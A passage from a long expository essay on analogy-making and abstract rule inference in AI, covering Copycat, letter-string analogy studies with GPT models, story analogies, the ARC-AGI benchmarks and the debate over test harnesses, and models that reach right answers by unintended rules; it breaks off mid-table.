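| xyz | Change any c to d (there isn't one) |
| xya | Change the last letter to the next one, and start the alphabet again after z |
| wyz | Change the first letter to the one before it |

The last answer, wyz, makes sense once one notices that abc starts the alphabet and xyz ends it. If a corresponds to z, then c corresponds to x, and xyz is a mirror image of abc. "Rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". Each slippage makes the other more reasonable, which is why wyz seems more insightful than an answer that changes only one thing, such as dyz.

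### How Copycat finds an answer

Mitchell wrote the program Copycat in the 1980s as Hofstadter's doctoral student. It has a workspace, which holds the strings and the structure it has found in them, and a network of concepts called the slipnet, in which related concepts such as "successor" and "predecessor" are close neighbours. The program runs many small pieces of code, called codelets, and picks which to run partly by chance. A number called the temperature controls how much chance matters, and it falls as the program finds more structure.

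A run that ends in wyz goes roughly like this:

1. Copycat puts abc, abd and xyz in the workspace and labels the letters with their positions, such as "rightmost". The temperature is high, so its choice of codelets is close to random.
2. Codelets notice that some letters are successors of their neighbours. This activates "successor" in the slipnet, and the program becomes more likely to look for further successors.
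3. A codelet compares abc with abd and proposes a rule: replace the rightmost letter with its successor.
4. Other codelets link letters in abc to letters in xyz. They tend to link c with z because both are rightmost.
5. Copycat tries the rule on z and fails, because its alphabet is not a circle. The temperature rises and the program breaks some of its links.
6. The failure also activates "last letter of the alphabet", which is connected to "first letter" in the slipnet. A codelet may now link a with z. That makes it easier to link c with x, and for "successor" to slip to "predecessor".
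7. Copycat rewrites the rule as "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor" and answers wyz.

Copycat answered xyd far more often than wyz, but its temperature was lower on average when it answered wyz, which means it had found a more coherent set of links. It can also treat a group of letters like a single letter. The University of Sussex's *Overview of Copycat* describes how, given iijjkk, codelets can group the letters into the pairs ii, jj and kk, and then group the pairs into a sequence, which makes iijjll the natural answer.

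Hofstadter and Mitchell place Copycat between symbolic programs and neural networks, because its concepts are explicit but their influence varies from moment to moment. It is still one of the clearest models of how a concept extends to new situations. However, its designers supplied every concept it uses, including "successor" and "opposite", so it does not learn concepts from data, which is the part of the Dartmouth aim that language models seem to have achieved.

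### GPT-3 and the altered alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave new letter puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used six kinds of change, including replacing a letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. In harder versions, solvers had to apply the change to something different, such as numbers instead of letters or a string that ran backwards.

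GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times the students'. Its accuracy also tended to be lower on the same kinds of puzzle as theirs, with a correlation of 0.70. Given "cold cool warm" instead of a string of letters, it could often move to the next step, "hot". Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had developed an abstract notion of successorship. This was a stronger conclusion than Mitchell's, who thought GPT-3 had the concept but did not apply it robustly.

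Any large collection of text contains many copies of the alphabet in its usual order and of some letter puzzles. To test GPT-3 without this familiarity, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet into xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse and included it in the prompt. In some puzzles, the change also skipped a letter. For example, if xylk becomes xylb, then tnjr becomes tnja, since b is two places after k in the shuffled alphabet and a is two places after r. GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in four of the six categories, while 121 students did about as well as on the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3's performance held up on removing repeated letters and on sorting, neither of which requires finding a new letter.

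In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more gradually, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. They recruited 263 people online. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People's accuracy stayed fairly constant as the alphabet became stranger, but the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. When the puzzles also required a slippage, people got only 36% right and GPT-4 27%. On the simplest puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than the Los Angeles students had, so GPT-3's original advantage depended partly on which people it was compared with.

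### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered alphabets were testing counting, which language models are bad at, because a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of their puzzles with the shuffled alphabet. A version that could write and run its own code did about as well as people, but it solved only 22.5% when told not to run code.

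A 2024 preprint of the reply, also by Webb, Holyoak and Lu, includes one of GPT-4's solutions. The puzzle was to change kwbf the way qahv changes to qahm. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the letters' positions in the shuffled alphabet, found that the last letter had moved from 15 to 17, added 2 to the position of f and got t. Nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered. It did equally well with a second shuffled alphabet that had never been published, so it can't have memorised the answers.

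Code helped more with some kinds of puzzle than others. The preprint's error counts imply that GPT-4 got 19 of 20 successor puzzles right but none of the 20 in which it had to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. Sixteen of those 20 wrong answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Webb and colleagues note that people also make many errors of this kind.

Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. Suppose that bfzt becomes bfzn in the shuffled alphabet, and a person must change pdic in the same way. The person can see that n comes right after t, find the letter after c, and answer pdis without knowing any letter's numerical position. Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of the puzzles. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that this is much of what analogy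 is for.

Counting also doesn't easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. Webb and colleagues had invented a test in which the solver fills in the missing entry, always at the bottom right, of a three-by-three grid of digits. GPT-3 scored higher than students, and de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the main effects with an open model, Mixtral. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, although it could locate the gap. People's accuracy was 72% on the original grids and 77% on the altered ones. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy or people's, so GPT-4 was not relying on familiar numbers alone.

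### Whether the models had the concept of a successor

Both sides tested GPT-4's grasp of alphabetical order and got very different results. Lewis and Mitchell gave it an altered alphabet and asked which letter came after a given one, and it was always right. Webb and colleagues asked how far apart two letters were in their shuffled alphabet, and it was right 10.8% of the time. The versions of GPT-4 and the alphabets differed somewhat, but the questions differed more. To solve an analogy, a solver needs to recognise that n follows t in the example and then produce the letter that follows c. GPT-4 could apparently produce the next letter without being able to reliably recognise how two given letters were related.

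Webb and colleagues treat recognising the interval as a prerequisite for the analogy, as eyesight is for reading. Hofstadter considers seeing what has changed a large part of making the analogy. The code experiment partly supports Webb and colleagues. Once GPT-4 had the positions as numbers, it identified the relation and applied it to new letters, so it clearly wasn't just repeating puzzles it had read. But its concept of a successor worked in fewer cases than ours does. A person with that concept can see a successor in almost any ordered list, while GPT-4 often couldn't unless it first turned the list into numbers.

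Stevenson and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat newer models. They gave simple letter puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models, using the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
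| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Claude 3.5 could name the next or previous item about equally well in all three lists, so not knowing the order doesn't explain its decline. The models also took the example literally in 5% to 21% of their answers, for instance by changing gh to gc because ab had become ac, while the adults and children essentially never did. Hofstadter wouldn't call these literal answers wrong, and Copycat often gives them, but they show that the models sometimes applied different rules from people.

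*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small models largely solved successor puzzles in the ordinary alphabet after two examples, but did worse on predecessor puzzles. One of them, a Gemma model, got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the last letter correctly. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that training to predict what comes next favours successors. In Copycat's slipnet, "predecessor" is the opposite of "successor", and the answer wyz depends on swapping them. A system that has learned mainly to continue a sequence has a less flexible concept of succession, even if it makes no mistakes on successor puzzles.

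### Stories

Letter puzzles leave out causes, which matter most in Gentner's theory. Gentner and colleagues wrote 18 sets of stories to test for matching causes. In one set, a mule thinks some pears look rotten, wants to find out, and can't reach them. In the matching story, a girl suspects some records are bad, wants to buy them to check, and can't afford them. In the non-matching story, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. The events are similar, but here her disappointment causes her low opinion of the records.

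GPT-3 did worse than students at choosing the matching story, and when the characters and setting differed from the original, it was not reliably better than chance. In Lewis and Mitchell's test, GPT-4 was right in 31 of 36 trials (86%), compared with 78% for people. But GPT-4 was right in all 18 trials with the matching story listed first and in only 13 of the 18 with it listed second, while the order made no difference to people. After Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the matching stories so that their sentences no longer resembled the original's, GPT-4 scored 72% and people 70%.

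These scores are weak evidence that people or machines are mapping causes, because a crude measure of overall similarity scores nearly as well as people do. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that BERT's representation of the original story was closer to the matching story than to the other one 78% of the time, and that people chose correctly 84.7% of the time.

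Better tests set surface similarity against shared structure. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes one from 2024, *Analogical Reasoning over Narratives*, on which language models did well when the analogous story also looked similar but struggled when its subject matter was different. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that, on another set of stories, larger models did better, but their advantage shrank as the stories got longer.

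Webb and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 could use an analogy to solve a problem. It solved the tumour problem only after reading the story about the general, and it could say which parts of the two stories corresponded. When two irrelevant stories were added, it missed the solution until it was told to think about the earlier stories. People show the same pattern. On a children's problem about moving gumballs between bowls, however, GPT-3 matched the parts of the two stories correctly but proposed contraptions that wouldn't have worked. Webb and colleagues attribute this to its poor grasp of physical objects, which seems right, since the mapping was correct.

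### Reasoning models

None of the language models in the altered-alphabet experiments was a reasoning model. Lewis and Mitchell explicitly left those for later work. Stevenson and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens (short pieces of text), too few to work through a problem before answering. The University of Amsterdam's *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025) described GPT-4o and the others as among "today's leading AI models", although reasoning models had been available for about a year.

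Nobody seems to have published a comparison between people and the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 on these alphabets, so we can't judge current models by the old scores. There is good reason to expect an improvement. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy on the shuffled alphabet, though not to the human level, and reasoning models have had far more training in working through steps. Many can also run code. It would be surprising if the best ones still failed the simple puzzles. But if they succeeded by numbering the letters, Lewis and Mitchell could still object that the models hadn't recognised succession the way a child does.

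*ARCANA* (Chen and Wang, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on distant analogies. It uses coloured-grid puzzles, similar in format to ARC, in which the solver has to connect changes in a grid with real objects or physical events. People solved them reliably and did clearly better than a range of language models. Chen and Wang suggest guiding models through a process that includes Hofstadter's idea of conceptual slippage. But a model can fail such a puzzle because it misreads the grid, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap is due to difficulty with analogy.

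## Inferring hidden rules in puzzles and games

Letter puzzles rely on an alphabet the solver already knows. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) uses coloured grids instead, and every puzzle has its own rule. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper about what a test of intelligence should measure.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

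Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because programmers can write the skill into a machine, as they did with chess, or give it an enormous amount of practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what a system knows before it starts, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalising is harder when the test cases differ more from those the learner has met. Suppose two learners each start with 10 units of prior knowledge and reach the same skill at the same task, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 190. The totals are 20 and 200, so the first learner scores ten times as high. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them by the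 lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, so the formula is mainly a guide to designing tests.

A test built on this definition has to control for what people and machines already know. ARC is designed to require only what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, which people have from infancy or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and that one group can have more members than another. It also includes simple geometry, such as symmetry and one thing being inside another. The puzzles contain no words and require no facts about the world.

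### A worked puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows between two and six pairs of grids, each with a "before" and an "after", as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after". Here is a small invented puzzle in that format, with letters for red, blue and green cells and dots for empty ones:

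```
Example 1                  Example 2                  Test
R R R R .    R R R R .     R R R . .    . . . . .     . G . . .
. . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . .    . . . . .     G G G . .
. . . . B -> . . . . .     . . . . . -> . . . . .     . G . . R -> ?
. . . . B    . . . . .     . . . B B    . . . B B     . . . . R
. . . . B    . . . . .     . . . B B    . . . B B     B . . . R
```

Each "before" grid is a list of 25 cells, but a person sees objects in it, because neighbouring cells of the same colour seem to belong together. In both examples one object stays where it is and the other disappears. The solver needs a rule for which object stays:

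| Rule | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the red object | Fits | Fails |
| Keep the tallest object | Fails | Fits |
| Keep the widest object | Fits | Fails |
| Keep the object with four cells | Fits | Fits |
| Keep the object with the most cells | Fits | Fits |

Two rules still fit the examples. The objects in the test grid have five, three and one cells, so the four-cell rule would leave the grid empty. That is logically possible, but most people would find it an odd solution. The better answer is the green plus sign alone. Neither example contained green or had three objects, so a solver that had learned only about red and blue shapes could not find this answer.

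### How solvers work

Program search was the first approach to make much progress. A programmer supplies basic operations such as "find the objects", "count the cells" and "erase", and the computer tries combinations until one turns every "before" into its "after". A short program solves the puzzle above by finding the objects, picking the one with the most cells and erasing the others. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the program. With 50 operations there are 125,000 sequences of three steps and more than 15 billion sequences of six.

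A program of this kind won the 2020 contest by solving 20% of a hidden set of puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025). By early 2024 companies had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, was about 34%. Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, put the best language model by itself at 18% and wrote that people could easily reach 85%.

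ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that now runs the contests, reported that the best score in the 2024 contest was 55.5%. Much of the improvement came from training at test time, which adjusts a network's weights for each new puzzle. For the puzzle above, the solver could hide the second "after" grid and train the network to produce it. It could also rotate the grids or swap the colours to get more practice examples with the same rule. After this brief training, the network attempts the test grid.

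Reasoning models instead keep their weights fixed and write out a long chain of steps, in which they can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 this way, and 88% when it could use 172 times as much computation. Until then, ARC had long seemed almost out of reach for language models.

Many recent solvers combine these methods. In one built by the AI company Poetiq, a language model writes code for each puzzle, the solver runs it, and the model fixes any errors. The solver then combines several independent attempts, The Decoder reports in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Another solver, SOAR, trains a language model on the record of its own searches and solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize reports. A language model is much better than a blind search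 at choosing which programs to try.

### ARC-AGI-2

In 2025 Chollet and colleagues released ARC-AGI-2. They removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules. A version of the puzzle above might also require the surviving object to take the colour of the smallest one. Most people can still solve most of the puzzles, and Case and Danger give a median time of 2.3 minutes per attempt. In May 2025, the AI model o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

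At the end of 2025, the leading commercial model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% and three other models above 94%. Ten models on the same list are tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the original test can no longer distinguish among the best systems.

The contest is a stricter test in some respects. Entrants' programs run offline, so they cannot use a large commercial model, and they face puzzles that nobody outside the foundation has seen. Their budget is also small, at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% in the results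 of 4 December 2026, and that three other teams also passed the 85% target. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and also attributes it to the hidden part of the test.

Keeping test puzzles hidden prevents a system from memorising the answers but not from practising on similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this problem knowledge-dependent overfitting. Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated the numbers in a puzzle into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so its training data evidently included ARC material. Under Chollet's definition, that material counts as experience. A score of 95.8% therefore shows that a model can infer new rules of this type, but not how efficiently it learned to do so.

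### Small networks trained from scratch

Some researchers avoid the problem of enormous training data by using almost none. The Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million weights, a very small fraction of the number in a large language model. It holds a draft answer and a separate set of working numbers, and repeatedly revises both. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 for the model. CompressARC has no previous training. It trains on one puzzle at a time, looking for the puzzle's shortest description, and solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

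Vakde's blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half. The program turns each pair of grids into a sequence and trains the network to predict the next item. It trains on the public practice puzzles and on the examples from the puzzles it will have to solve, with their answers hidden. Each puzzle gets its own learned list of numbers, which lets one network handle many rules. On ARC-AGI-2 the network solved only 7%, but Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026.

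These results weaken the argument that a machine must read a trillion words before it can learn rules from a few examples. Vakde's network learned from about a thousand puzzles. Without using a neural network, Case and Danger solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by searching for programs that were both accurate and short, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Their preference for short programs plays the same role as the prior in Tenenbaum's number game.

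But these systems can only solve ARC puzzles. Chollet's formula averages over a range of tasks, so a network that learns efficiently in one narrow area would score badly across a wider range. Vakde also notes that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles appears in the training puzzles, so the network has to recognise and recombine concepts but doesn't have to discover new ones.

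### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-1 and 2, someone has already chosen informative examples for the solver. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver has to find its own. At each step of a game, the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Nobody tells it which cells form objects, what the actions do or how to win. One game is a kind of maze with guards and patrols. The player has to discover that the patrols move and are dangerous, and where it is supposed to go.

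The score depends on both whether a system completes a level and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If the median player needed 20 actions, a system that needs 60 gets less credit for the level than one that needs 20. To score 100%, a system must complete every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

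That is considerably better than an ordinary person does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The average is this low partly because half of those who complete a level take at least as many actions as the median, and those who give up on a level get no credit for it. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that any one person would score 100%.

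A harness is the software around a model in a test, which decides what the model sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. A second version, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. The scores rose quickly in 2026 on the standard harness and even more quickly with the adapter:

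| Model | Month | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best on the standard harness, with 81.2%, according to Faisal.

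Models that do well on the earlier puzzles can still do badly on the games. According to ARC Prize's list, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October 2026, and Inkling 2 Small, released the next month, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.6%. Harnesses may account for part of the difference. Still, working out a rule from examples that someone else has chosen seems to be much easier for these two models than finding out what to look for by acting. Gopnik's objection that children run their own experiments applies to them to some extent, but much less to the models at the top of the table.

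### Astra's models of the games

ARC Prize examined the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing and found that the model had invented a compact shorthand for each game. In one game, the player presses controls to change the lengths of coloured mechanisms. Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. It also noted "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)", which gives the position of the control for each operation. In another game, it recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, which way the player was facing, and that the player was carrying nothing.

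These notes closely resemble the model Minsky asked for in 1955, which would join abstractions of sensations and of actions and let the machine try out solutions. "Extend" and "rotate" are motor abstractions, since they describe an action by its effect rather than by the cell the player presses. The coordinates connect each abstraction to the movement that carries it out. Nobody supplied Astra's vocabulary. Winston's program started with "supports" and "touches", but Astra had to find out that a coloured strip was a mechanism with a length.

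The notes also affected how Astra played. On the standard harness, Astra relies on them to carry conclusions from one move to the next, so it could hardly have scored 62.7% if they were useless. But its much higher score with the adapter suggests that the notes left out a lot of useful information. They record part of what the model knows about a game and don't show how its network represents that knowledge.

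When Astra could write and run code, it built something even closer to Minsky's idea. In the maze game, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added programs for combat and the patrols' movements, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. Rochester had described the same cycle of predicting, comparing and changing the engine when he borrowed Craik's picture of the brain. ARC Prize points out that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the comparison with people is not fair in this setting.

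Other researchers have built harnesses that require a model to work like this. One of these, Schema, by Zeng and colleagues, makes a language model decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 95.35% with Schema. The Schema score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Even so, repeated attempts alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

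These results don't establish that writing the rules as a program is what improved performance. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, notes that an earlier agent combined a program of the game with scheduled simplification and exact checking against past observations, so its performance could not show which of the three mattered. The same question applies to Schema. Astra's case is more informative about the Dartmouth aim in one respect, because it adopted its notation without a harness that told it to write a model of the game.

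### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI began the argument in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on a set of simple-looking games. OpenAI found that the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see some of its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. When the software kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

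This casts doubt on earlier diagnoses of what the models lacked. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize identified the errors by studying 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. Some of those errors may reflect real weaknesses, but a model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning will look less capable than it is.

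ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same conditions and that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with it. Deciding what to write down is also part of the skill being measured, because a player who sums up a game in three accurate lines has abstracted from it more successfully than one who needs the entire history.

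Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, takes a middle position. In a reply to OpenAI quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

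A test described by the website Noqta supports Chollet's distinction. A harness tuned to particular public games brought Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. In cases like the first, the harness's builders have probably done some of the abstracting themselves. By contrast, a setting that only preserves memory contains no information about any game. General-purpose systems can also raise scores substantially. NVIDIA (2026) reports that an agent system it describes as general-purpose raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from about 30% to 100%.

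Both the model and the harness made a very large difference to the scores, so the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. On a harness that preserved memory, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on non-public games that Sol had found harder.

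The adapter is also closer to the conditions in which people played, since people can remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The 99.9% score is therefore more relevant for a comparison with people, while the 62.7% score is more useful for measuring how well a model can decide what to remember. Private reasoning may not be the main thing the adapter preserves. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% on the standard harness. If that setting really leaves little private reasoning to keep, most of the gain must come from a better record of the game itself.

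### Cost and the meaning of a perfect score

Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817. People received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize calculates that this comes to about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. At that rate, the cost of Astra's run would cover more than 1,400 attempts, far more than the number of games in the test. But most of the human fee pays for people's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses in a session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity.

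Astra needed fewer actions than people, though. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to stay more efficient. It thought that even an AI that could solve a game would need far more exploration, which turned out to be wrong. Brute-force methods still need many actions, but leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the mechanics.

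The advantage depends on the harness and the budget. In the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3, where entries again had to run offline, Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. An earlier entry by the team that year used a freely available model with 27 billion weights. According ​to ARC Prize, its builders found that handmade tools made the results worse. So a much smaller model can make considerable progress on the games, and does not necessarily need people to tell it what to look for.

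ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The main reason for caution in the report, which Chollet reviewed before publication, is that the games are small, closed worlds in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The real world is messier and often has no fixed goal to discover. The report still concludes that Astra meets ARC-AGI-3's challenge, which was to build causal models of unfamiliar environments efficiently and reach goals without instructions.

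That conclusion seems right, and it covers two of the demands in the Dartmouth proposal: predicting with an abstraction and using it to search for a solution. Astra may still have reached the right actions through rules the designers did not intend. This objection is serious for scores on single grids but weaker for a game with many levels, where a wrong model of the mechanics will usually lead to a wrong prediction eventually.

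A better objection is that counting actions measures only how much experience a system needs during a game. Chollet's own 2019 definition also counts what the system learned beforehand, and a language model gets far more experience in training than people bring to a game. Astra learns these skills more efficiently than most people if we count only the experience gained during play, but nobody has shown that it comes close to them when its training is included.

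## Right answers reached by unintended rules

An ARC score counts correct grids, so a solver gets the same credit whatever rule it followed. The score therefore measures performance and may be a poor guide to competence, the underlying ability. Similarly, a pupil may pass a multiplication test by memorising the answers, or fail it by misreading the numbers despite knowing how to multiply.

Mitchell gives a medical example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). A neural network classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Rulers often appeared in the photographs of malignant lesions but not in the others. The network had learned a real pattern in the photographs, but that pattern wouldn't help diagnose a patient whose lesion was photographed without a ruler.

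### RAVEN and Bongard problems

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test from the 1930s, the test-taker sees a grid of designs with one missing and chooses the design that completes it. In 2019, researchers used a computer program to generate RAVEN, a collection of simplified multiple-choice puzzles of this kind, to test machines. The program made each wrong answer by changing one property of the right one.

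Suppose a puzzle's answer choices are a large black triangle, a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black circle. Most are large, most are black and most are triangles, so the large black triangle is probably right, whatever the puzzle was. Networks could learn to solve many such puzzles from the answer choices alone. In 2023 Mitchell told CACM that deep-learning systems had succeeded on puzzles of this type by finding shortcuts, without learning humanlike concepts.

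Bongard problems, which the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised in the 1960s, rule out that shortcut because they offer no answers to choose from. The solver sees six pictures on the left and six on the right, and has to state the concept that distinguishes the two sides. For example, the shapes may be large on the left and small on the right.

### ConceptARC

ARC's solvers also have to construct their own answers, but many of its puzzles combine several concepts, so when a solver fails, it is hard to tell which concept it lacked. In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell published ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format. It covers 16 concepts, including "above and below", "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles that use it in different ways, and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480.

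The first language models tested on it did badly. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found that GPT-4 did far worse than people, and that GPT-4V, the version that takes images, did much worse than the text version.

Reasoning models had closed much of the gap by 2025. Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, which first appeared in October 2025 under another title. The models received the puzzles as images or as text, with each colour written as a number from 0 to 9, and in some conditions they could write and run Python code. The human answers came from people who had solved ConceptARC online for the original study and had seen the puzzles only as images.

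The table shows the share of correct grids at medium reasoning effort, with one attempt per case:

| | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | | 73.0% | |

With text input, o3 did slightly better than people. Claude scored 60.2%, or 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format are counted.

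### The rules behind the grids

The researchers also asked each model to state its rule, as the people had done. They compared the rules with those ConceptARC's designers had in mind and sorted them into three classes. An intended rule uses the designers' concept, an unintended rule fits the examples without using that concept, and a wrong rule does not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the highest and lowest objects disappear. A person wrote: "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude's rule was much the same. o3 proposed removing the smallest objects, which doesn't fit all the examples. Gemini sorted the objects from fewest to most cells, broke ties by colour code, and removed the first two.

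Gemini's rule fits every example in that puzzle by coincidence. The same thing happens in this invented puzzle, where all the shapes have the same number of cells and only the colour codes can separate them:

| | Top shape | Middle shape | Bottom shape | Left by the intended rule | Left by Gemini's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
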